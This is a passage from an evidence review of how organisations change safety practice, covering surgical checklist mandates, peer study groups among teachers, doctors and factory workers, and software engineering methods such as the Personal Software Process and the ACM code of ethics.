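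A mandate can easily produce a record of compliance without changing what people do. In a typical Ontario hospital, a coordinator, often an operating room nurse, decided whether a team had completed the checklist, and the ministry published the hospital's percentage. The nurse could tick the box in a second, whereas getting a surgeon to stop and listen might take several minutes and an argument. A low percentage made a hospital look bad in public, but a high one looked just as good if the teams had stayed silent as if everyone had spoken. This can happen without anyone lying, because most people would say that a team "did the checklist" even if it had covered only half the items in passing.

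Comparing patients' outcomes by how fully staff completed the list is a weak test of fidelity, because completion can depend on how sick the patient is. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death for patients with a fully completed list were 77% lower than before the list was introduced. Patients with a partly completed list did no better than before, and those with none did worse. But staff completed the list less often in emergencies and for sicker patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the poor result for patients without a completed list. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality* has a similar weakness. It reports that 5.3% of patients died where staff reported using the list and 7.1% where they did not. The difference remained after adjustment, but adjustment can account only for recorded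 factors.

### Why the results conflict

The most popular explanation for the Ontario result is that hospitals introduced the checklist poorly. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the checklist's creation, told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists won't save lives if teams treat them as "just ticking a box". This explanation fits what observers saw elsewhere. It also fits the result in South Carolina, where hospitals took twelve steps to introduce the checklist and death rates fell.

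Still, this explanation is a little too convenient, because supporters can apply it to any failure after the event. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used some special measure or educational programme to introduce the checklist, though the province neither standardised these nor required team training. Many were presumably short courses, with the limits that short courses have. If a lack of enthusiasm explained the failure, we would expect early adopters to have done at least slightly better, but hospitals that adopted the list before the April 2010 rush did no better than those that came later.

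A further difficulty is that team training may work without the checklist. In an American study of high-risk operations, 23.6% of past patients had complications. The rate was 15.9% after staff attended three one-hour sessions on teamwork, and 8.2% when they also used the checklist. Half of the improvement therefore came without the checklist. The other half is uncertain, because only 73 patients had an operation with the checklist. A British hospital gave staff a one-day teamwork course and six weeks of coaching to improve their use of the checklist. Complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, while they fell slightly in a comparison group. The study had too few patients to adjust for differences between patients, so the rise may mean nothing, but the result hardly supports the idea that better training makes a checklist more effective.

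The background trend may have made several of the successes look larger than they were. One of the eight pilot hospitals was in Auckland, and other researchers later examined its records for the 18 months before and after the checklist was introduced. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) summarise the findings in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths within 90 days fell from 4% to 3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and patients' outcomes had been improving from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist was introduced. A similar trend in Ontario would have made the checklist look more effective than it was, so it can't explain the poor result there.

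Ontario's researchers measured outcomes in the fourth to sixth months, and trying longer and shorter periods made little difference. Critics might say this was too early to detect a change in how people talk to each other, but the eight-hospital study began collecting data in the first week of checklist use and found its large effect almost at once. Early measurements could as easily exaggerate a benefit, since staff pay most attention to a list when it is new.

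A rare follow-up study in Switzerland compared high-risk patients treated before a checklist was introduced with those treated just after, one year later and two years later. The rate of repeat operations for infected wounds fell from 3.0% to 1.6% and was still 1.7% after two years. Hospital deaths were higher in all three later periods than before the checklist, and the increase was significant in the first.

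The ceiling effect, which means that a method can't improve much on practice that is already good, is a more persuasive part of the answer. In *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) reviewed 25 studies of the WHO list and divided them by national wealth. Deaths fell significantly in three of the four studies from developing countries and in none of the 13 from developed ones. Complications fell significantly in five of six studies from developing countries and five of 14 from developed ones. A team that gives antibiotics on time to 30% of patients has far more to gain from a reminder than one that already reaches 98%. However, later results from South Carolina and Scotland, which are both rich, don't fit this pattern. Death rates are also lower in rich countries, so a study there needs many more patients to detect the same relative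 fall.

Of the 25 studies that de Jager and colleagues reviewed, 20 measured complications, which fell significantly in ten and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 studies and rose in one. Only four of the 25 studies had a concurrent comparison group. The reviewers suspect that journals favoured positive results, and they are also suspicious of very large improvements. If about half of all surgical complications are preventable, even a perfect checklist could cut them by no more than about half, yet some studies reported falls of 60% or more.

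Qaiser and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion from 13 studies, reporting that deaths fell in 12 of the 13 and complications in nine of ten. Their conclusion differs mainly because they counted the direction of each change, whether or not chance could explain it, and by this method Ontario counts as a success. They also left out six studies in which hospitals had modified the checklist, although the WHO recommends modifying it.

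Neither of the two randomised trials in de Jager and colleagues' review settles the question. In one, researchers at an Indian hospital randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. With the checklist, 5.7% of patients died, compared with 10% without it, but the share with any complication hardly differed (46% against 52%). The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in. They may have carried habits from the checklist into the other operations, which would hide a benefit, or taken more care when using it, which would exaggerate one.

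The other trial introduced the list to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, one after another in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. However, the analysis excluded about a quarter of the operations that should have had the list, because staff did not comply with it. If the excluded patients were the emergencies and the very sick, as in the Dutch hospital, the remaining patients would have looked healthier than the comparison group. The trial is therefore better evidence about operations where staff used the list than about what happens when a hospital decides to introduce it, which is what a manager considering a mandate needs to know.

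The list probably does some good overall, mostly where it gets people to do a specific step they had been missing. Deaths halved in the first study, but other hospitals can almost certainly not expect so large a drop. Introducing the list carefully probably matters too, though no one has shown this by assigning some hospitals to introduce it carefully and others to do so hastily.

### What a mandate adds, and what it can cost

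The clearest benefit of a mandate is that more hospitals adopt the checklist. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* notes that a national alert required every hospital in England and Wales to introduce it by February 2010. All 101 of the Ontario hospitals had one by September of that year. South Carolina's voluntary programme took years, and 44 of the state's 58 hospitals did not finish it.

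A checklist with a weaker effect can save as many lives as one with a stronger effect if more hospitals use it. Suppose that South Carolina's 22% reduction in deaths was real and applied to the 40% of surgery done in the 14 hospitals. If patients elsewhere were at similar risk, deaths after surgery would have been about 9% lower across the state (0.40 × 22%). The best estimate for Ontario's compulsory checklist was a fall of 8 or 9% across the province. Both figures are uncertain, and Ontario's true effect may be zero. But South Carolina's voluntary programme, though more admired, may not have saved a larger share of lives.

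A mandate also makes it easier for junior staff to challenge senior colleagues. A nurse who wants a surgeon to stop can say that the rules require it, instead of saying that she thinks he should. This helps only if managers support her when he objects.

Apart from box-ticking, the main drawback of making a checklist compulsory is that people lose the chance to fit it to their work. For *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023) interviewed 51 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and administrators in five rich countries. A Canadian administrator recalled managers telling staff, "You'll do it or else." Many interviewees were using a version that somebody else had written years before, and did not know who had changed it or why.

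Small changes to a checklist can matter a great deal. One British anaesthetist's team moved the question about blood loss to a meeting before the operation, because matching blood takes at least an hour, which is too long to wait once the patient is anaesthetised. A team in New Zealand removed a question about whether anyone had checked the anaesthetic machine, because someone already had that job and staff found the question faintly insulting. Interviewees often said that people took more ownership of a list once they had helped to change it. The interviews can't show that patients did better as a result, and people who volunteered for an hour-long interview about checklists were probably keener on them than most.

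Adapting a checklist can make it too long. Several teams had added items after an accident or a near miss. Each addition is sensible, but if the list only ever grows, people will eventually rush it. In hospitals that had built the list into their electronic records, by contrast, changing anything had become slow and complicated.

An engineering manager could make the pause compulsory before any long training run, and let the engineers who start those runs write the questions and remove the ones that no longer help. To find out whether it works, she should have someone observe the pauses instead of counting completed forms. Each Colorado hospital learned which items its teams were covering from about 100 quiet observations, made by existing staff over no more than six weeks.

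## What do peer study groups achieve?

Surgical teams most often skipped the parts of the checklist that made them talk to each other, and talking is mostly what a peer group does. Colleagues describe how they do a job, agree to try something new, and report back on how it went. Supporters hope this will change habits and norms that courses and checklists don't, and some good trials suggest that it can. But in most of those trials someone outside the group chose its topic, so they are weak evidence about groups that choose their own.

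### Who chooses the subject

Gersten, Dimino and colleagues (2010), in *Teacher Study Group*, call self-directed groups "learning communities". The teachers in them decide what to learn and how, perhaps by reading a book or inviting an expert, and can change the subject whenever they like. Gersten's team knew of no rigorous study of how these communities affect pupils.

In a facilitated group, the leader or the programme chooses at least the subject. Peer coaching doesn't need a group, because one colleague watches another work and comments.

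A programme's name often doesn't show whether its groups are facilitated or run themselves. Many European family doctors belong to quality circles, groups of 6 to 12 health professionals who meet regularly to reflect on their work and improve it. The members normally choose the topic, the method and the facilitator. But when Rohrbasser, Harris and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research in *Quality circles for quality improvement in primary health care*, they found only one study of circles doing their usual work. In the others, researchers had mostly formed new groups or given existing ones a programme to follow. Trials of quality circles therefore mostly test facilitated groups, although ordinary circles largely run themselves.

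In engineering, the volunteers who promoted testing at Google were closer to a self-directed peer group, as are some AI safety reading groups.

### How a group could change its members' habits

Suppose an engineer tells her group about an overnight training run that produced eight hours of unusable output, and her colleagues work through the case with her. The advice to read some sample outputs first is then easier to remember, because they associate it with a failure that disrupted a colleague's work.

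After the group discusses a worked case, an engineer tells the others that she will read ten samples before her next run, and she knows they will ask about it. She also learns that the engineer everyone admires already does this, so it stops looking like a precaution for beginners. When her tool can't display the samples, a colleague shows her a workaround. A course can include the worked case, but it has usually ended by the time she needs help.

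The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Rohrbasser and colleagues collected earlier reviews of the separate techniques that quality circles use. In those reviews, facilitation had good results, as did audit and feedback (measuring people's practice and showing them the result). Using respected local colleagues to promote a practice had a small effect.

The evidence was inconclusive for journal clubs, in which doctors read research together, and for significant event analysis, in which they discuss something that happened in their own practice, such as an error. These two techniques are the closest to giving an engineering team a few hours a month to study failures. Both techniques may still work, but those with better support also include either a person whose job is to keep the discussion useful or data on what the members actually do.

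### Study groups for teachers

Gersten's team tested facilitated study groups in a cluster randomised trial of 19 schools in three large American city districts. They assigned each school either to hold the groups or to carry on as before, and analysed results for 81 first-grade teachers. Groups of three to eight teachers met twice a month from October to mid-June to work on how they taught vocabulary and reading comprehension. They held 16 sessions of about 75 minutes, or 20 hours in all. Four of the five facilitators had doctorates in education.

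Each session followed the same four steps:

1. The teachers reported how the lesson they had planned at the last meeting had gone, and what had not worked.
2. They discussed an assigned reading about research on teaching, and the facilitator prompted them if they missed the main points.
3. They looked at a lesson they were about to teach from their usual materials and talked about its weaknesses.
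4. They rewrote that lesson, together or in pairs, to make use of the research.

They taught the new lesson before the next meeting, and the cycle began again. It includes most of the proposed mechanisms. The lesson is a worked case, planning it together is a kind of public commitment, and reporting on it at the next meeting is a chance to get help.

In April and early May, observers who did not know which schools had study groups watched each teacher's reading lesson and counted particular teaching techniques. Teachers in the study groups scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the comparison teachers for comprehension and 0.58 higher for vocabulary. The average member therefore scored higher than about 81% of the comparison teachers for comprehension and about 72% for vocabulary.

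Those effects are a little smaller than the median of 1.09 for behaviour in the safety training trials, but Gersten's study groups were compared with teachers who had also been trained. The comparison teachers' schools belonged to a federal reading programme that required regular training, and the teachers had attended a summer institute and other sessions during the year. In California and Pennsylvania, the study groups counted towards the same required hours. The trial therefore comes fairly close to comparing a study group with ordinary training, which is the comparison a manager needs.

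The results for pupils were less clear. The estimated effect on oral vocabulary was 0.44, just small enough to be due to chance, and there was no significant effect on reading vocabulary or comprehension. The researchers calculated that their small trial had on average only a 28% chance of detecting effects on pupils of the size they observed, so it would usually have missed real benefits of that size.

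There are also reasons for caution about the effect on teaching. The research team wrote the observation scale themselves, and it counted the kinds of techniques the sessions taught. They did not observe the teachers beforehand, so they relied on chance to make the two groups similar. Most importantly for judging lasting change, the observers visited before the programme had finished, when the teachers were still meeting every fortnight with colleagues who would ask about their lessons. The trial doesn't show how they taught after those meetings ended.

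Teachers in the study groups changed how they taught, even though they did not report significantly more trust and respect among their colleagues than the comparison teachers did. This suggests, contrary to the usual account, that a peer group can work without first becoming a close-knit team. The planning and reporting may also have contributed more to the change than the relationships among the teachers.

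We can't tell from the trial whether the groups would have done as well without the set programme, because every group had one. Facilitators did differ in how closely they followed the plan, covering about 95% of it in the California district, 75% in Pennsylvania and 69% in Virginia. The effect on comprehension teaching was also largest in California (1.33), followed by Pennsylvania (1.12) and Virginia (0.62). But the effect on vocabulary teaching was largest in Virginia, where facilitators followed the plan least. With so few schools in each district, either pattern could easily be chance.

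Later work by the same team does not fill this gap. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Impact of Teacher Study Groups as Observed Teaching Practice and Student Vocabulary* describes a larger trial in 61 schools. The researchers shortened the programme to ten sessions and gave the comparison teachers the same number of training hours. *Conceptual Replications of the Teacher Study Group Approach to Professional Development* (Gersten, Dimino and colleagues, 2024) adds a third trial, with teachers of American history. In all this work, over 18 years, the groups followed a programme that researchers had designed.

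### Lesson study and peer observation

Lesson study, which comes from Japan, gives teachers more control. A group plans a lesson together, and one member teaches it while the others watch and take notes. They meet afterwards to discuss what worked and use what they learned to plan the next lesson. When Gersten's team described the method in 2010, it had promising case studies but no experiments to support it. The team had left observation by colleagues out of their own programme because they thought it would make teachers anxious and strain their support for each other.

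English researchers have since tested both lesson study and peer observation in randomised trials, and the official evaluators found no improvement in pupils' results. However, Burgess, Rawal and Taylor reported in *Teacher Peer Observation and Student Test Scores* (2021) that pupils did better in schools where teachers observed and scored each other.

The two teams reached different conclusions about peer observation even though both used the same experiment in English secondary schools, so the difference must come from how they analysed the results. An effect that appears under one reasonable analysis and disappears under another is probably small, if it exists at all.

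The English results do not directly contradict the American ones. Gersten's team found a clear change in teachers' practice but an uncertain change in pupils' learning, whereas the English evaluations mainly measured pupils' results. Teachers in England may also have changed their methods without improving exam results. The trials of safety courses found a similar gap between behaviour and outcomes.

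Neither of the English programmes, lesson study and peer observation, was a fully self-directed study group. Lesson study lets teachers choose the content but prescribes the procedure, and peer observation is closer to coaching. A null result for either therefore does not show that groups of colleagues who set their own agenda would fail.

### Doctors' groups

Quality circles began in manufacturing, on the theory that production-line workers often know best how to improve the line. Family doctors developed two versions. At McMaster University in Canada, a doctor named Premi reported in 1974 on six years of meetings at which colleagues discussed clinical cases and updated their knowledge. These meetings developed into practice-based small-group learning, which spread to Britain, Ireland and elsewhere. Dutch doctors in Nijmegen began meeting in 1979, and gradually shifted their focus from learning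 to changing how they practised.

*Factors Influencing the Implementation of Antimicrobial Stewardship in Primary Care* describes Swiss circles that are a good example of the second approach. Doctors and pharmacists compare how often each doctor prescribes antibiotics, and which ones, with the figures for the rest of the group and for doctors outside it. They go over the current recommendations, agree on a local policy for each common infection, and apply it. Every year or two they revise the policy and discuss what has changed.

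Rohrbasser and colleagues listed 24 quantitative studies of such groups and recorded whether each reported an improvement. Sorting their list by design and subject gives the following totals.

| What the group tried to improve | Randomised trials reporting success | Other studies reporting success |
|---|---|---|
| Following clinical guidelines | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Prescribing, including its cost | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
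| Ordering tests | 3 of 3 | None done |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1 of 1 | None done |
| Total | 9 of 13 | 11 of 11 |

All 11 studies without randomisation were favourable, compared with nine of the 13 randomised trials. The contrast is sharpest for guidelines, where four of the five non-randomised studies included warnings about how far to trust their results. One would expect this difference if background trends or keen volunteers had inflated the results of the weaker studies.

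Counting successes is a crude method, as it was for the surgical checklist, because it ignores the size of each effect. One team also wrote all three reports on ordering tests. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, and they suspected that researchers had published their successes more readily than their failures. An earlier paper, *Exploring why quality circles work in primary health care* (Rohrbasser, Mickan and Harris, 2013), described the effects on behaviour as positive but small and unpredictable.

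Groups seem to do better with prescriptions and tests than with guidelines for conditions such as asthma or dementia. This may be because a prescription is a single decision that a doctor makes many times a week, and it leaves a record, so the group can see whether anybody has changed. Following a guideline may involve a dozen different actions, most of which colleagues don't see. The one successful randomised trial on guidelines supports this explanation, since it combined discussion with feedback on the doctors' own prescriptions. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known, and some of the unsuccessful groups may have had similar data.

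Some of the best evidence that talking to colleagues adds something to just receiving feedback comes from one of the trials on ordering tests. Verstappen and colleagues (2004) compared small-group work with ordinary feedback alone, and the review lists the group version as effective.

Only one of the 13 randomised trials measured anything close to safety practice. In that trial, efforts to improve the safety culture of general practices led staff to report more incidents. Reporting is useful, but the result doesn't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

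There is little evidence about how long the benefits last. Richards and colleagues (2003) asked whether doctors' education groups produced a sustained change in prescribing, and Rohrbasser's team counted the result as a success. But the study compared the doctors' prescribing with historical data, so a background trend could explain the apparent lasting effect.

### Managers and sales staff

Business researchers have looked more directly at what happens after the meetings stop. In *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance* (2018), Cai and Szeidl arranged monthly meetings for the managers of randomly chosen Chinese firms. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020), Sandvik and colleagues paired sales staff so they could ask each other for advice. Performance improved in both experiments, and some of the improvement lasted after the meetings ended.

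These results make it more believable that people can keep what they learn from peers. But they measure business performance, not safety, and the difference could matter a good deal. A salesman who copies a bad technique will soon notice that he is selling less, and he has every reason to keep a good one. An engineer who stops checking her training runs may save time for years before anything goes wrong, so her experience encourages her to keep skipping the checks.

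The researchers also created the groups and pairs, so the experiments show what can happen when an organiser brings suitable people together. They are weaker evidence about colleagues who organise themselves.

### Safety advisers on the shop floor

The most relevant experiment on safety tested peer coaching. Brahm, Loch and Riquelme, in *The Breakdown and Recovery of Cooperation in Large Groups*, studied a programme that the consulting company DEKRA Insight sells to factories, shops and warehouses. It starts with a team of 8 to 12 front-line workers who volunteer as safety advisers. An adviser asks a colleague for permission, watches him work for 10 to 20 minutes, and fills in a sheet listing risky behaviours, such as standing in the path of a moving load. She tells him about any she sees but never records his name.

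After the first few months, the advisers recruit and train others. The work is unpaid and comes on top of their normal jobs. The company estimates that the original advisers spend about 7% of their time on it in the first year, or nearly three hours of a 40-hour week.

Brahm and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million of these observations at 88 sites. From a set of 1,352 sites, they chose those with accident records from two years before the programme began to three years after. They judged that the sample did not differ significantly from the rest. They found that the programme reduced accidents but worked less well as it grew, especially once a site had more than 15 or 20 advisers. People who joined later gave less feedback and stopped sooner.

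To separate the number of advisers from how hard each one worked, the researchers used a simple identity:

observations per worker = (observations per adviser) × (advisers per worker)

At a hypothetical site with 250 workers, ten advisers who each make ten observations a month produce 100 observations, or 0.4 per worker. If the site later has 40 advisers but each makes only four observations a month, the total rises to 160, or 0.64 per worker. A manager would see the programme growing, but the figure would have been 1.6 per worker if all 40 advisers had made ten observations each.

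Economists usually explain this kind of decline by pointing out that the person who gives advice receives only a share of its benefit. Suppose an hour of advice saves the group ten hours of trouble, shared equally among 20 people. The adviser gets back half an hour for the hour she spent, so she is better off leaving the job to others. Yet if all 20 spend an hour advising, each saves ten hours and comes out nine hours ahead. In a larger group, the adviser's share is smaller and she has even less reason to help.

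A larger group does not always lead its members to contribute less, though. Contributors to the Chinese Wikipedia did not contribute less when it had more users, perhaps because people enjoy giving to a larger audience. Brahm's team argue that the safety advisers lost motivation because the first few had already earned most of the available reputation and prospects of promotion, leaving little for the fortieth adviser.

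The researchers then tried to reverse the decline with an experiment they had registered in advance. Normally any adviser could approach any worker. At each experimental site, they assigned half of the advisers to advise only particular groups of workers, while the other half carried on as usual. An adviser became about five times as likely to meet the same worker again. More people volunteered and advisers gave more feedback, while risky behaviour and accidents fell.

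At some sites, the researchers also named the groups and told members who else belonged to them, hoping to create a sense of identity, but this cancelled the benefit. At other sites, they posted lists ranking advisers by how much feedback they had given, which made no difference. The researchers conclude that the groups worked because the same people kept meeting, so someone who gave help could expect help in return. Team spirit and the fear of looking lazy seem to have contributed little.

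The named groups probably failed because revealing who was in each group weakened the programme's promise of "no spying, no naming, no blaming". The ranked lists are also a reason to be cautious about public commitment, although they are only an indirect test of it, because a list on a wall is different from a colleague asking you how it went.

In the experiment, both halves of each site worked side by side, so advice given in one half could have spread to the other and made the difference look smaller than it was. The advisers also followed a company's procedure, with a full-time coordinator and a list of behaviours to watch for, so the experiment shows how to organise peer coaching but provides little evidence about what people would choose to study if left alone.

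### Engineers who drew up their own safety rules

The clearest example involving engineers is a case study without a comparison group. *Community of Practice* (Machles, Bonkemeyer and McMichael, 2010) describes 140 field engineers who installed and repaired computer equipment for the healthcare division of Misys, a software company. A community of practice is a group of people who do the same work and share its problems, jargon and tricks, whether or not they work side by side. These engineers were spread across the United States and usually worked alone. They had far more injuries than office staff, mostly strains from lifting heavy equipment in cramped rooms.

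The company's safety staff asked the engineers about the causes instead of assuming they already knew. An early group discussion showed why a single rule for everyone would not work. An engineer in Nevada liked the idea of carrying a small stepladder because he drove a van, but a colleague in Manhattan who travelled by subway thought it impossible.

The safety staff held these discussions over lunch during the engineers' annual technical training, with no managers present. They went through past injuries without naming anyone and asked how else people might get hurt. The engineers then proposed remedies and criticised each other's ideas. They supplied most of the answers, but the safety staff chose the subject, led the discussion and objected to ideas that would create new hazards. The process was therefore facilitated, although Machles and colleagues call it self-directed.

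Several of those answers became standard procedure. Engineers had to note safety problems on a form before each installation, and managers used the form to arrange help. The company barred anyone from doing a heavy or awkward lift alone, and hired temporary workers where no second engineer was available. It also gave every engineer a hand cart. By contrast, managers at another company had bought expensive electrical safety tools without asking their technicians, who found the tools impractical and did not use them.

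Machles and colleagues report lower compensation costs and credit the hired help with reducing back injuries. This is plausible, since two people lift a server more safely than one. But the company had chosen the field engineers for their bad injury record, and bad records tend to improve without intervention. It had also started urging staff to report injuries early, which changes the number of claims even if nobody works more safely. The programme began in mid-2006 and the figures end in late 2007. One of the three writers managed the engineers' training, so the evaluation was not independent.

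The case is better evidence that engineers know things about their own hazards that managers don't. The group got the company to provide equipment and an extra person to help, a solution that didn't rely on engineers remembering to lift correctly.

### Volunteers, bad habits and lapsed meetings

Self-selection is the most serious problem with the favourable studies of peer groups. People who volunteer to spend their lunch hour discussing safety are probably more careful than those who stay away. Suppose that the engineers who join a study group already read sample outputs before 70% of their overnight runs, while the others do so before 40%. Six months later the figures are 75% and 45%. A report comparing members with non-members would show a 30-point advantage, although both groups improved by 5 points.

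Random assignment removes this bias. Gersten's team randomly assigned whole schools, and only three of the 84 teachers dropped out, so keen teachers could not have ended up concentrated in one half of the trial. But random assignment doesn't show how unwilling people would respond. The teachers received payment and had to attend at least 14 of the 16 sessions to stay in the study. A company with more volunteers than places could draw lots and learn whether the group helps volunteers, but it would still not know whether the group helps anyone else.

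Brahm's results offer some hope about less enthusiastic people. The new structure raised effort by changing who advised whom, without replacing the advisers. Later advisers had therefore done less at least partly because of the old arrangement, and not only because they were less committed.

Groups can also teach people the wrong thing. The Misys engineers were reluctant to claim compensation for injuries, because some of them saw it as a sign of weakness. They shared that norm as thoroughly as they shared useful tips. Colleagues can't correct a mistake that they all make. The risk is greater in a self-directed group than in a facilitated one, because the group can choose comfortable subjects and nobody has the job of objecting.

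Outside information is a better protection. The Swiss doctors compare their prescribing with that of doctors outside the circle, and the safety staff at Misys checked the engineers' ideas against legal requirements. An engineering group could similarly look at a sample of its members' actual training runs and occasionally invite someone from another team. The group would lose some independence, but its members could keep their privacy. Both the failed experiment with named groups and the lunches without managers suggest that people speak more freely when nobody records who said what.

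Finally, study group meetings lapse because they are among the easiest things to cancel when work is urgent. Scotland made groups of neighbouring medical practices, known as clusters, part of its national system for improving care. *Progress of GP clusters 2 years after their introduction in Scotland* cites a 2018 survey of 38 doctors who led them. Of these, 65% said that their cluster had developed a supportive and trusting atmosphere, but only 32% thought they had enough support from the local health authorities, and only 16% had adequate administrative help.

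Those clusters more often had goodwill than someone to book the room and prepare the data. Employers can provide that person fairly cheaply. The original American study groups needed a facilitator and 20 hours of each teacher's time over a school year, and 84% of members said they would definitely or probably volunteer for another. This suggests that people would keep coming, although the teachers had just been paid to attend and may have been more easily satisfied than engineers with deadlines would be.

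## Which methods have changed how software engineers work?

Companies have also tried courses, checklists and volunteer groups with software engineers. The most demanding course took about a day a week for 15 weeks, so it is a useful test of whether the effects of ordinary safety courses fade simply because the courses are short.

### A course in measuring your own mistakes

Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, introduced the Personal Software Process (PSP) in 1995. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 21*, he describes how he tried applying principles meant for whole software organisations to his own work. He started with balancing chequebooks, learned nothing from it, and then began writing programs in Pascal.

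An engineer who follows the Personal Software Process (PSP) uses records of her past programs to estimate how long the next one will take. She logs her time and every defect, however trivial, and reviews her design and code before testing them. She uses the log to find which habits cause the most trouble, so she can change those first. In the standard course she practises this on ten programs, and a teaching assistant returns her paperwork until it is right.

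DePaul University's lecture *PSP* quotes Humphrey as saying that software professionals won't try disciplined methods without evidence that they work, and can't get that evidence without trying them. He made the course long enough for engineers to collect the evidence from their own programs.

When Lutz Prechelt and Barbara Unger taught the Personal Software Process (PSP) course at the University of Karlsruhe in Germany, testing found an average of about 20 to 40 defects per thousand lines of code in the first three exercises and fewer than ten by the tenth. The exercises differed, though, and students might have improved with practice anyway. Twelve students in Uruguay later did the exercises without the PSP techniques, and their results suggest that repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement.

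In *A controlled experiment on the effects of PSP training*, Prechelt and Unger (1999) tested whether the benefits carried over to other work. They gave the same programming task to 30 students who had just taken the course and 20 who had not, most of whom had taken an advanced Java course instead. Students took between 3 and 50 hours to write a program that turns telephone numbers into memorable words. They earned 50 marks if their program passed an acceptance test, less 10 for each failed attempt.

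| Result | PSP students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken as a multiple of the student's own estimate | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average reliability on ordinary phone numbers | 90% | 94% |
| Average reliability on unusual but permitted phone numbers | 83% | 48% |
| Average number of programs completed per hour of work | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The PSP students' programs handled unusual inputs much better, which is close to the aim of safety practice. The students also made more realistic estimates. They generally worked more slowly, but the slowest students were all in the other group. On many of the measures, the PSP students also differed less from one another, which Prechelt and Unger consider an important benefit in itself because a project often suffers most from its worst part.

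Chance did not decide who took which course, so the groups may have differed from the start. The comparison group even included four very capable students who had volunteered in order to "prove that PSP-trained people are not better than others". (Two of them later took the PSP course.)

Students who had learned the PSP had instructions to remember what it recommended for writing defect-free software. Only 10 of the 29 PSP students with usable records logged their time or defects, although the whole method is based on logging. One student admitted afterwards, "I should really have performed a code review, but I didn't."

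Humphrey suggested that Prechelt and Unger's teaching methods might explain the results, or that the students might not be using the PSP properly. Prechelt and Unger rejected the first explanation because their students had improved during the course about as much as Humphrey's. They accepted a version of the second, concluding that most of the students had used few or none of the techniques.

Defenders of the surgical checklist similarly attributed the Ontario result to staff not using the checklist. The evidence of non-use is better among software engineers, but a manager gains little from a good method that people don't use at work.

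The results don't show that keeping logs helped the students. Among those who finished the task, students who kept logs took 17 hours on average, compared with 12 for those who didn't. Four of the five PSP students who gave up had also kept logs. Prechelt and Unger suspect that weaker programmers stick to the techniques more closely, which is plausible, but the time spent logging may also explain some of the difference in hours.

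### Why PSP graduates stop

In *Why don't they practice what we preach?*, Humphrey (1998) calls getting engineers to use effective methods consistently one of the most intractable problems in software. In the same paper, he describes the Team Software Process, a companion method for whole teams.

*Implementing Concepts from the Personal Software Process in an Industrial Setting* (El Emam, Shostak and Madhavji, 1998) reports that none of four former PSP students working in industry was still using the techniques. Four people are too few to establish a rate, but the result is consistent with Prechelt and Unger's experience of teaching about a hundred students in Karlsruhe. They estimated that only a third would regularly use the techniques after the course. Another third seemed to lack the self-control, and for the rest it might depend on where they worked.

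An earlier paper from Karlsruhe, Prechelt, Unger and Gramberg's *Experience Report* (1997), names the need for self-discipline and the lack of good tools as the main obstacles. An engineer who has to record every defect by hand needs more discipline than one whose software does it for her. Prechelt and Unger add that the paperwork starts to help only after an engineer has done it for quite a while. During the course, an assistant would send back work that lacked a log. In most jobs, people would notice a late program but not a missing log.

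Fashion may also have played a part. Meyer (2021), in *Time to resurrect PSP?*, thinks PSP fell out of favour because it treated development as a strict sequence of activities just as the industry was moving towards building software in small increments. He argues that engineers should ignore the sequence and keep the core discipline, starting with a log of everything they do.

The PSP results are therefore evidence against the idea that a longer course would solve the problem. The course gave participants fifteen weeks of practice with personal feedback, far more than any employer is likely to offer, yet most graduates stopped keeping logs, its central habit, almost at once. They may still have kept a less visible habit, such as taking more care with unusual inputs, which would explain why their programs were better.

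### Reading a code of ethics

At the other extreme, an employer can ask people to read a statement of principles. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it to guide members' decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does.

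In one study, 63 students and 105 professional developers each imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code of ethics and saw a short version, with the full text available. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two courses of action in each of 11 dilemmas, or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from questions that developers had posted online, about issues such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer.

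The code did not significantly change how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. The researchers tracked whether the students opened the code or spent time on the page about the company, and excluding the two who apparently had not read it did not change the result.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write such software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) of those who had not. With groups this small, the code of ethics could plausibly have lowered the share who agreed by as much as 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 24. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit on that question, but it found no sign of one.

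The test was also narrow. Both groups had heard that the company valued ethics, and people answering a questionnaire full of dilemmas can tell that it is about ethics. If the code helps mainly by making busy engineers notice that they face an ethical choice, the experiment had already done that for both groups. People's answers about an imaginary company may also differ from what they would do with a real manager waiting.

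A smaller result may be more useful. None of the 19 students who said after the questionnaire that they recognised the Volkswagen case had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. The students weren't randomly assigned to know about the case, and those who follow the news may simply be more scrupulous. But the result fits the idea that a specific failure is easier to apply than a general principle. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a one-page account of the scandal. In NC State's announcement of the results (2018), Murphy-Hill leaves open what the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

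### Telling reviewers what to look for

In most software companies, a colleague reads each code change before it goes into the product. This practice, called code review, is repetitive enough to suit a checklist.

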